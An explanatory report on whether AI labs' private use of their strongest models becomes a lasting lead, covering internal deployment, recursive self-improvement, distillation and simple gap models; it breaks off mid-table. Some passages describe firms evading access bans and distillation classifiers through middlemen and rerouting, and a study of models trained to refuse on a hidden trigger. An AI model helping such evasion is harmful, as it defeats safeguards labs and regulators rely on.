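# The advantages of controlling the most capable AI models in security, research and infrastructure, and whether other developers can match them

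## What it means to control the most capable models

As of early December 2026, a small number of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company that holds one of the few most capable models at a given time is a *leading lab*. The *other developers* are the rival AI companies, startups, universities, software makers and public bodies that build AI or software without such a model. Some of the rivals publish *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Leading labs sell access to very strong models, but they also hold stronger ones that only their own staff use. They can use those for their own research, code and defences before anyone else has them. Competitors, customers and governments all have a stake in whether that head start becomes a lasting advantage and whether a rival with enough money can cancel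 it.

### What a leading lab controls

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Whoever holds the file can copy it, train it further, or make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. People who pay for the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI never receive the file. They send text to the company's computers, get text back, and pay by the token, which is a word or part of one. In November 2026, Anthropic priced its newest models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

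The model file can't run without computing power. The number of chips a lab can use determines how many copies of the model can work at once. One copy can help one programmer, while a thousand can read through an entire operating system in parallel. Even leading labs run short of computing power. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it planned to include the model in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. A lab in that position has to decide how to divide its machines between paying customers and its own researchers.

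The developer also chooses who may use the model, and in what form. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally but reserved Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, with selected biology researchers to follow. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's count, that happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also screen for *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a competitor that buys access to Fable 5 could still have trouble learning from it.

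Governments can override this choice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company responded by switching both models off for all customers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards. The government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls at the end of the month. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so for those weeks the company could not fully decide which of its staff used the models.

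Controlling the most capable models also gives a developer a head start of some months with a better tool, often with fewer restrictions. An *internal model* is one that its maker uses in-house and has not released to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system already does useful work there. They point out that employees often get more than customers ever will. A lab may give its researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, let the model read the company's private code, and allow it to start training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and had described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

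The length of this private period varies, and outsiders can usually establish only a minimum. For example, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and the public got it on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI's staff must therefore have had some version of the model at least three weeks before its customers did, and probably earlier, since a lab has to finish a version before sending it out for testing. OpenAI also gave SecureBio access to a variant without biological safeguards, which it has not released.

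The *internal-external gap* is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Its size is hard to measure, and it varies by task because safeguards remove only some abilities. A programmer building an online shop lost almost nothing by using Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5, whereas someone probing a network for weaknesses fell back to Opus 4.8.

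### How public, restricted and internal models came apart

Labs held back language models long before most people had heard of them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November.

For some years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone with a modest amount of money could usually buy nearly the best model. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a better model, before it launched ChatGPT, and did not sell it until March 2023. By the summer of 2025, AI Frontiers reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious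 mathematics competition, which it planned to keep in-house for months more. Google's engineers worked with an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data.

Some of the delay before release was caution, since testing a model takes time. AI Frontiers also argued that a company whose model can do the work of software engineers and researchers has good reason to use it before selling the same help to competitors, and that this commercial motive would get stronger as models improved. Still, in those years the public mostly had to wait, and everyone outside the lab waited equally long.

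On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. It gave access to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair them before attackers had a comparable tool. Partners could keep using the model by paying for it once their free credits ran out, so it was a finished commercial product that only some organisations could buy.

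The flaws were real, and the maintainers of the affected software patched the ones that Anthropic described in detail. Some people were still skeptical of the announcement. OpenAI had given a similar warning about GPT-2 and published the model within the year, and a company that is already ahead loses little by saying that its product is too powerful to sell.

Nine weeks after the April announcement, Fable 5 offered all customers the abilities of a Mythos-class model, except for hacking and most biology. OpenAI likewise gave unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model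 GPT-6 Astra*. A month later, Anthropic sorted its security users into three tiers of access, which teams could apply for based on their work.

By November 2026, there were three levels of access to the most capable models. Anyone could pay for Claude Fable 5.2 or for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its frontier model for the hardest projects. Organisations with an approved purpose in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. No customer could use the models at the third level. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. Some results from unreleased models are public. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with a research version of Claude that the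 company had kept in-house, solved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Insiders' description "far more powerful" doesn't specify how large the gap is, and outsiders can't easily measure it. As Kwon and Casper observe, a model kept inside a company doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and independent tests that soon follow a release, unless the company decides to speak about it.

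The most capable models may permanently stay inside the companies that build them. According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use, because the companies had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. That would leave each company as the only user of its new models. One option was to let outsiders benefit through particular products, such as science or business software, without general access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

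### Where an advantage could show

A better model could help its owner in many ways, but three fields matter most here: research, security and the resilience of infrastructure.

Research is the search for new knowledge and methods, including better ways to build AI. To develop a drug, for example, scientists pick a spot on a protein where it could attach, design a molecule to fit, and start again if the design fails. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could carry out this sequence with design software and no human help, and the company's own protein specialists estimated that the model made parts of the process about ten times faster. An AI lab can use the same abilities to design its next model.

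Security is the protection of software and data from attackers. A hospital's patient records system, for example, almost certainly contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that would let an intruder in. The hospital is safe only if someone finds the flaw and installs a *patch*, or repair, before a criminal writes an *exploit*, a working way to use the flaw. Strong models speed up the work of both defenders and attackers. In an Anthropic test that Axios reported, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw.

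*Infrastructure resilience* is the ability of computing systems to keep running through faults, attacks and shortages, and to recover quickly. It allows a shopper's card payment to go through even when a data centre has just lost power. Much of the work behind it is tedious maintenance of old code, which the models can now do very quickly. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. To be resilient, a payment system also needs spare machines, electricity and people who know what to do when it goes down.

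### What counts as matching a leader

Matching a leading lab can mean several things. In the simplest sense, a rival matches the leader when it has an equally capable model, however long that takes. A company that publishes a model as strong as Mythos 5.2 next summer will have matched Mythos 5.2, even if Anthropic has a stronger model in its data centres by then.

Having an equal model *as early* is much harder than having one later, and only the former removes the head start. In AI Frontiers' discussion of theft, a foreign competitor that waits for a public release and then steals the model stays a few months behind, so to catch up it has to steal the internal version while it is new.

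A developer can also get the same practical result without having an equal model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. A small firm that installed the update fixed the flaw on its machines as well as Anthropic could have, without access to Mythos.

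These tests can produce different results for the same company in the same month. The small firm has matched the leader's result on that one flaw but remains far behind in capability. An AI company that trails by six months may be capable enough to sell a good coding assistant, but still be too late if the leader has spent that time using its model to build a better one. Results can also vary by field, because a patch helps everyone who installs it, while a lab can keep a research finding to itself.

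There are roughly three views of what happens next. Some people expect the lead to grow by itself, because a lab can use its best model to build the next one, then repeat the process. Rivals without such a model would fall further behind with every round.

Others expect the lead to shrink over time, because ideas, employees and model outputs move between companies, and reproducing an advance costs less than making it first. On this view, a leading lab has to keep making new advances just to stay a few months ahead.

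The remaining camp holds that ownership matters less than access. If labs offer their strongest models to the people who run banks, hospitals and shared software, as Anthropic began to do with Project Glasswing, those people can get much of the benefit without building their own model.

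## The view that a lead in capability grows by itself

People who expect the lead to grow describe a loop in which each model speeds up the research behind the next, so rivals with weaker models gain less each time. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. In January 2025, Amodei applied the idea to countries in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and suggested that the United States might turn a temporary lead over China into a "durable advantage" because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. Twenty months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the loop had started, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

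### How a better model could speed up its successor

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and supervising training runs, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff are handing more and more of both to Claude. People still choose most of what to work on, but Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at that kind of work, so each researcher can direct much more of it.

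A lab gets help from its newest model before its customers do. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said staff had become so much more productive that OpenAI would ship some products at its 2026 developer conference instead of in mid-2027. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) started from this remark and asked whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others.

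Meta is on the other side of that lead. It reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, and it may have good internal models. But by the time Meta can buy one generation of Claude, Anthropic's researchers may already be using the next, so a public release doesn't necessarily close the gap. Liberty also describes a wider loop, in which a better model improves the lab's chips and software. A lab that gets more out of each chip can run more experiments. OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip. Astra then helped program the chip, and on selected parts of a language model the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

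None of this shows that Astra helped OpenAI finish its next model sooner. Sottiaux was describing product plans, and a company can ship features sooner without finishing its next model any sooner. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a model "significantly more capable" than Astra, but Liberty points out that Astra may have come too late to help build it.

### Why labs might release less

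Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that rivals will increasingly be unable to buy the leader's best model, and so will not have the same tool. The argument starts from the delay between a model's internal use and its public release. As progress quickens, a delay of the same length covers a larger difference in capability. If research went twice as fast, a three-month delay would hold back as much progress as six months did before.

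Patel also expects the delay to get longer, because releasing a model takes a lot of work. A lab has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure deployment with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It has to train the model for tasks that its own researchers hardly need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. All this takes effort away from building the next model.

Politics could also discourage labs from releasing their models. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, though employment data don't yet show this happening. If each release then threatened another group of workers, a lab might fear a public or government backlash, which it could avoid by using the model only in-house.

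Meanwhile, the benefits of release would shrink, Patel argues, because a lab can earn much more in the long run by being first to *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, than by selling a little more of what it has now. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) highlights the passage where Patel supports this with figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, about a third of all Claude usage was Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The firm also estimated that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that the internal-external gap will widen by default, and proposes a rule that would tie internal use to public release.

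The figures fit Patel's description of a company that mainly builds AI and serves customers on the way, but they don't show that Anthropic could do without those customers, whose payments help buy the chips. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, discusses this problem for a lab that wants to hide a period of very fast progress. Investors want to see users and revenue, employees might leak, and training might require feedback from customers. The post suggests that the lab could keep selling weaker models for money, or sell limited access in fields such as quantitative finance, where slightly more intelligence is very profitable. It estimates that such a project would cost very roughly $10 billion to $100 billion and notes that private companies had financed a $54 billion gas project, but it still considers a secret project somewhat unlikely.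 Patel's prediction is easier to fulfil because a lab can withhold a model without hiding its existence.

After Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators concluded that the public had permanently lost access to the best model. They thought people might later get a model as strong as Mythos, but that the strongest model at any given time would stay out of reach. They expected the gap between public and withheld models to widen as models improved, and thought OpenAI and Google were unlikely to act differently because both had similar policies. A lab with a different policy could still release the strongest model to the public for a while.

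They were partly right. Fable 5 soon gave the public most of Mythos's abilities, but in November the labs' strongest models were still in-house. That had been true to some extent before April too, and it's unclear whether the gap is widening. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by the evaluation group METR to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. This average doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank over that period.

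The labs may also hold models back for reasons that Patel doesn't give. The employees who spoke to Mills were mostly worried about safety, and some wanted their companies to stop training new models. Stopping would slow the leader down instead of extending its lead.

### What economists found about leaders and followers

Economists asked whether leaders pull away from followers long before AI labs existed. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied two competing firms that each decide how hard to work at getting ahead, with chance also affecting the result. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined payoffs, which are profits minus the cost of effort.

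For example, suppose two labs with equal models undercut each other's prices and earn $4 billion each. If one pulls ahead, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Their combined profit is higher when they are unequal, at $11 billion rather than $8 billion. The leader gains $6 billion by pulling ahead, while the follower gains only $3 billion by catching up, so the leader has more reason to work hard. But suppose equal labs earned $6 billion each, perhaps because their customers had different tastes. The leader would then gain $4 billion by pulling ahead and the follower would gain $5 billion by catching up, so the follower would try harder.

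The cost of effort complicates this, because firms also drift towards positions where they can make less effort. In some of Budd and colleagues' simulations, the follower worked harder even though every other influence favoured the leader.

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modeled two firms that compete for one buyer after another, with each sale lowering the winner's costs. They call it "increasing dominance" if the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and they define a stronger version in which the leader's chances rise with the length of its lead. Both versions are certain to hold if the firms' *discount factor*, the weight they put on future profit compared with today's, is low enough or high enough. Between those extremes neither is guaranteed, and Cabral and Riordan constructed cases in which both fail for firms that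 have nothing more to learn after two sales.

This result doesn't easily apply to Patel's scenario. In Cabral and Riordan's model the leader extends its lead because it keeps selling, whereas Patel expects the leading lab to sell less of its best work. A lab that learned a lot from its customers would learn less if it kept its models in-house.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes another way for a leader to pull away, even when the firms' combined payoffs stay the same. Two firms have fixed research budgets and must choose between two methods. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change. The follower therefore has a reason to try a different method, even if it is a bit less likely to work. The leader has a reason to copy the follower, because it has more to lose than to gain from a change in the gap.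 As a result, the follower takes the weaker method more often and, on average, falls further behind. An AI company that trails by a year might similarly bet on an unusual design because copying the leader would never put it in front.

Cabral's result holds when the leader is far enough ahead and one method is only slightly better than the other. If one is much better, both firms choose it. Having only two competitors also matters. Cabral compares the contest to a sailing race, where the leader of two boats can copy its opponent's moves. With more boats, the best strategy is much harder to work out, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research.

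### A simple model of the gap

A small mathematical model, meant purely as an illustration, helps to show how strong the loop would have to be. Suppose each developer's capability rises according to

dx/dt = r(1 + kx)

Here x is the developer's own capability, in points above the level at which AI gives researchers no help, r is the number of points its researchers would gain each year without AI, and k is the fraction by which each point speeds up their work. If k is 0.01, a model at 20 points makes research 20% faster.

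Now take two developers with the same r and k, and call the difference in their capability G. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

dG/dt = rkG

The gap compounds at a yearly rate of rk and doubles about every 0.69/(rk) years. The table shows what happens if r is 10 points a year, and the leader starts at 20 points and the follower at 15.

| k | Leader's pace at the start (points a year) | Follower's pace at the start (points a year) | Time for the gap to double | Follower's delay |
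|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | never | 6 months |
| 0.01 | 12 | 11.5 | about 7 years | 5.1 months |
| 0.1 | 30 | 25 | about 8 months | 2.2 months |

Any k above zero makes the gap grow, but a small k makes it grow too slowly to matter much. k would have to be about 0.07 for the gap to double within a year. At that value, a lab at 20 points would do research 2.4 times as fast as it could without AI.

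Both developers follow the same path, so however large k is, the follower reaches each level a fixed number of months after the leader. With k at 0.1, the gap in points doubles every eight months while the follower stays 2.2 months behind. This is Patel's point that the same delay comes to cover more capability. The delay would grow only if the leader had another advantage, such as more chips, which would give it a higher r.

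The model also assumes that each developer works only with its own AI. If the follower can buy a public model at 18 points, its research speed depends on 18 points instead of 15, and the gap initially grows by 2rk points a year instead of 5rk. If the leader sold its 20-point model immediately, with no restrictions on using it for AI research, both would work at the same speed and the gap would stay at five points. Much of the case for a growing lead therefore depends on labs withholding their best models. The model also leaves out the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower, which would narrow the gap.

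### Where the argument is weak

The value of k is very uncertain. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). By "leading", the company meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This suggests that k is above zero, but a share of tasks doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

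Even if k is large now, it could fall. Anthropic acknowledges that progress may level off, or that chips and electricity may run short. It also discusses Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI can help with 80% of research work, and the other 20% takes as long as ever. If one lab's model does its share ten times faster, the lab's research goes about 3.6 times faster. If a rival's model does that share twenty times faster, the rival's research goes about 4.2 times faster. The rival's model is twice as fast, but its research is only 17% faster, and neither lab can ever speed up its research more than five times. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

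*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other possible bottlenecks. New ideas may get harder to find, labs may have to retrain each model from scratch, and experiments may need a lot of computing power. The presentation treated none of these as decisive, and suggested that progress in AI software might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research. Nobody has yet observed a lab where AI does all the research. If computing power then limited progress, the lab with the most chips could overtake the one with the best model.

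Several companies share the lead, which is a bigger problem for the idea that one will pull far ahead. Since the gap grows in proportion to its size, two labs that start nearly level stay nearly level for a long time. Amodei described recursive self-improvement as starting across the industry, so Anthropic's closest competitors are getting faster too.

When labs are that close, one that is slightly behind could take the lead by being the first to find a much more efficient method. Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing power. Most of these save a little, some halve the computing power needed, and a few cut it by a factor of about ten.

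The lead has already passed from one company to another. OpenAI led for about three years with little competition, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, and had early use of its own models throughout. By late 2025 and early 2026, insiders nearly all agreed that Anthropic had moved ahead in the areas that mattered. Second Thoughts blames a lack of focus at OpenAI, whose plans ranged from video to wearable devices and a social network. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that a lead grows by itself, although AI did much less of the research in those years, so k was probably smaller.

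A leader can also decide to go more slowly. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this period absurdly short. Two weeks would take little off a lead measured in months. And the leader may speed up its rivals without meaning to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

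The argument is therefore stronger for the leading labs as a group than for any one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI can each use a strong internal model to keep up with the other. A university or startup has no such model, so its researchers have to use whatever the labs choose to sell.

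## The view that a lead in capability wears away

People who expect the lead to shrink think copying an advance takes far fewer resources than making it. Even an announcement without technical details helps competitors, because they learn that the advance is possible.

Politicians and companies often argue that the United States should drop AI safety rules to stay ahead of China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that this only makes sense if moving faster now can produce a lasting lead. Abiri calls this the "durable lead assumption" and thinks the evidence contradicts it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better, the best US model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and almost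 twelve times as much private investment.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were close to the highest score they could be expected to reach, so the leaders had little room to pull away. The comparisons also cover only public models and end before AI did much of the labs' research. Open-weight models have since stayed some months behind the best public ones. Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority could matter a lot if it brought a decisive military or security benefit.

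### How distillation works

Distillation is the most direct way to learn from a competitor's model. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 96% and Sydney 3%. The student learns the right answer and which wrong answers are plausible.

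A competitor who pays for access to a commercial model usually gets only text, so it trains its own model on that. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this method. The developer sends thousands of questions to the commercial model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

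The student learns much more if it sees how the teacher reached an answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school maths problems. The model solved under 1% of them at first, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On harder competition problems, worked solutions raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student may have been too small to follow the harder solutions.

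Labs can make distillation less effective by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. In the same experiments, the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, though usually more than from answers alone.

Distillation copies common behaviour better than rare behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teacher models that refused almost every request containing a hidden trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, but students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities could inherit much more. General skill at benchmark tests transferred far more easily, and some of it came through even when the training text was just sequences of numbers. A competitor would therefore probably copy a teacher's everyday coding style more easily than something the teacher does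 once in 100,000 conversations.

A student model can also score well on tests but behave differently from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which distillation changed a model's social biases without affecting its ordinary test results. A developer that copies a careful model's abilities may therefore end up with a less careful model.

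It also matters whether the two models share an origin. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared teachers in a form of distillation where the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. When both models had the same origin, a student that practised on short maths problems in English came close to its teacher's level on problems in Chinese and on much longer ones. A stronger teacher of a different origin helped less. These were small models, but if the result holds for large ones, Anthropic would gain more from using Claude to train a smaller Claude than a competitor would from using Claude to train its own model.

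### How much distillation explains

US companies have complained for years about Chinese developers distilling their models. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

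The most detailed accusation came in September, when the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional bans through a grey market of middlemen called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions between teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route whenever a lab blocked one. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, even though Anthropic had built classifiers into Fable 5 to catch distillation.

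The agencies concluded, mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. But scale doesn't show how much the student models gained. Developers train large models from scratch on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small part of the total, though they could matter a lot in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, several months after R1 came out, so it could only have helped with later versions.

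Reuters found similar disagreement in November, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. A US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a reason to hold their view, since the US government wants to justify restrictions on China and people close to Chinese developers want those developers to get credit for their own work. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributes.

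Several outside observers are closer to the second position. The researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese labs' published work. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's outputs are a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese labs wouldn't slow down much without them. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for Chinese labs' rapid progress. A direct test would compare two copies of a Chinese model, one trained with data from American models and one without. Without such a test, the agencies' evidence doesn't fully support the word "core".

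Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American developers also borrow from China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

### What researchers publish and what they take with them

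Published research spreads more slowly than model outputs, but competitors can learn more from it. A paper may describe a model's design, its training data and the experiments that led to it. Another developer can test these ideas cheaply on a small model and use the ones that work in its next large model. Developers also learn from open-weight models, which they can inspect and retrain. By Abiri's figures, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large models that others can adapt for many purposes) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before.

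Leading labs now publish much less about their best models. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Much of the open work comes from followers such as DeepSeek. The leaders can use it too, so it speeds everyone up and doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

Employees know things that never appear in papers, such as which promising experiments failed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as labs became more secretive, their efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees changing jobs. A company can sue a departing employee who takes its code or confidential documents, but it usually can't stop that person from using general skills and experience in a new job.

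Abiri adds that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, so some of them might take their knowledge back there. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions have so far stayed there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Staff moves therefore probably help the leading labs keep up with each other more than they help a distant follower catch up.

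### Why cheaper training helps followers and leaders

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of that. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months.

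Abiri treats falling costs as one of the main reasons that leads don't last. DeepSeek, for example, reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, against roughly $100 million for US competitors. Abiri notes that the full development cost was probably much higher. The US security agencies call the $6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that they say DeepSeek took from American models.

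Cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it, from a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys better performance over time, including for the company with the biggest budget. Suppose the cost of training halves every year. After three years, a follower can spend $125 million on a model that would once have cost $1 billion. But a leader that still spends $1 billion can now train a model that would have cost $8 billion at the start. The follower has caught up with the leader's old model, but the leader has a better one and will be the first to find out what it can do.

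In practice, leaders also increase their budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, more than twenty times the minimum cost of GPT-3. Rich labs can also hire more of the researchers who find efficient methods, and can keep those methods secret, which weakens the access effect.

Developers who are behind do catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending another billion dollars would barely improve them. If a company only wants to sort customer emails, a cheap model may soon be as useful as the best one. But even a small lead could remain valuable where people compete directly. For example, a trading firm whose model is slightly faster than everyone else's can take most of the profit.

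### Adding the spread of capability to the gap model

The simple gap model in the previous section assumed that nothing spreads from the leader to the follower. Now suppose the follower also picks up part of the leader's advantage, at a yearly rate d. If the leader has capability x and the follower has capability y, the follower's progress becomes

dy/dt = r(1 + ky) + d(x − y)

The leader's equation stays the same, so subtracting one from the other gives

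dG/dt = (rk − d)G

The gap grows if the leader gains more from using its better model to speed up research than the follower gains from copying (rk > d), and shrinks if the follower gains more (d > rk).

Suppose researchers would gain 14 points a year without AI, and each point of capability makes research 5% faster. Then r is 14, k is 0.05 and rk is 0.7. The leader starts at 20 points and the follower at 13, a gap of 7 points. The follower reaches each level about 3.3 months after the leader. The table shows the position a year later. These values are arbitrary and only for illustration.

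| d | Gap after a year (points) | Follower's delay after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 3.3 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 months |
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.1 months |

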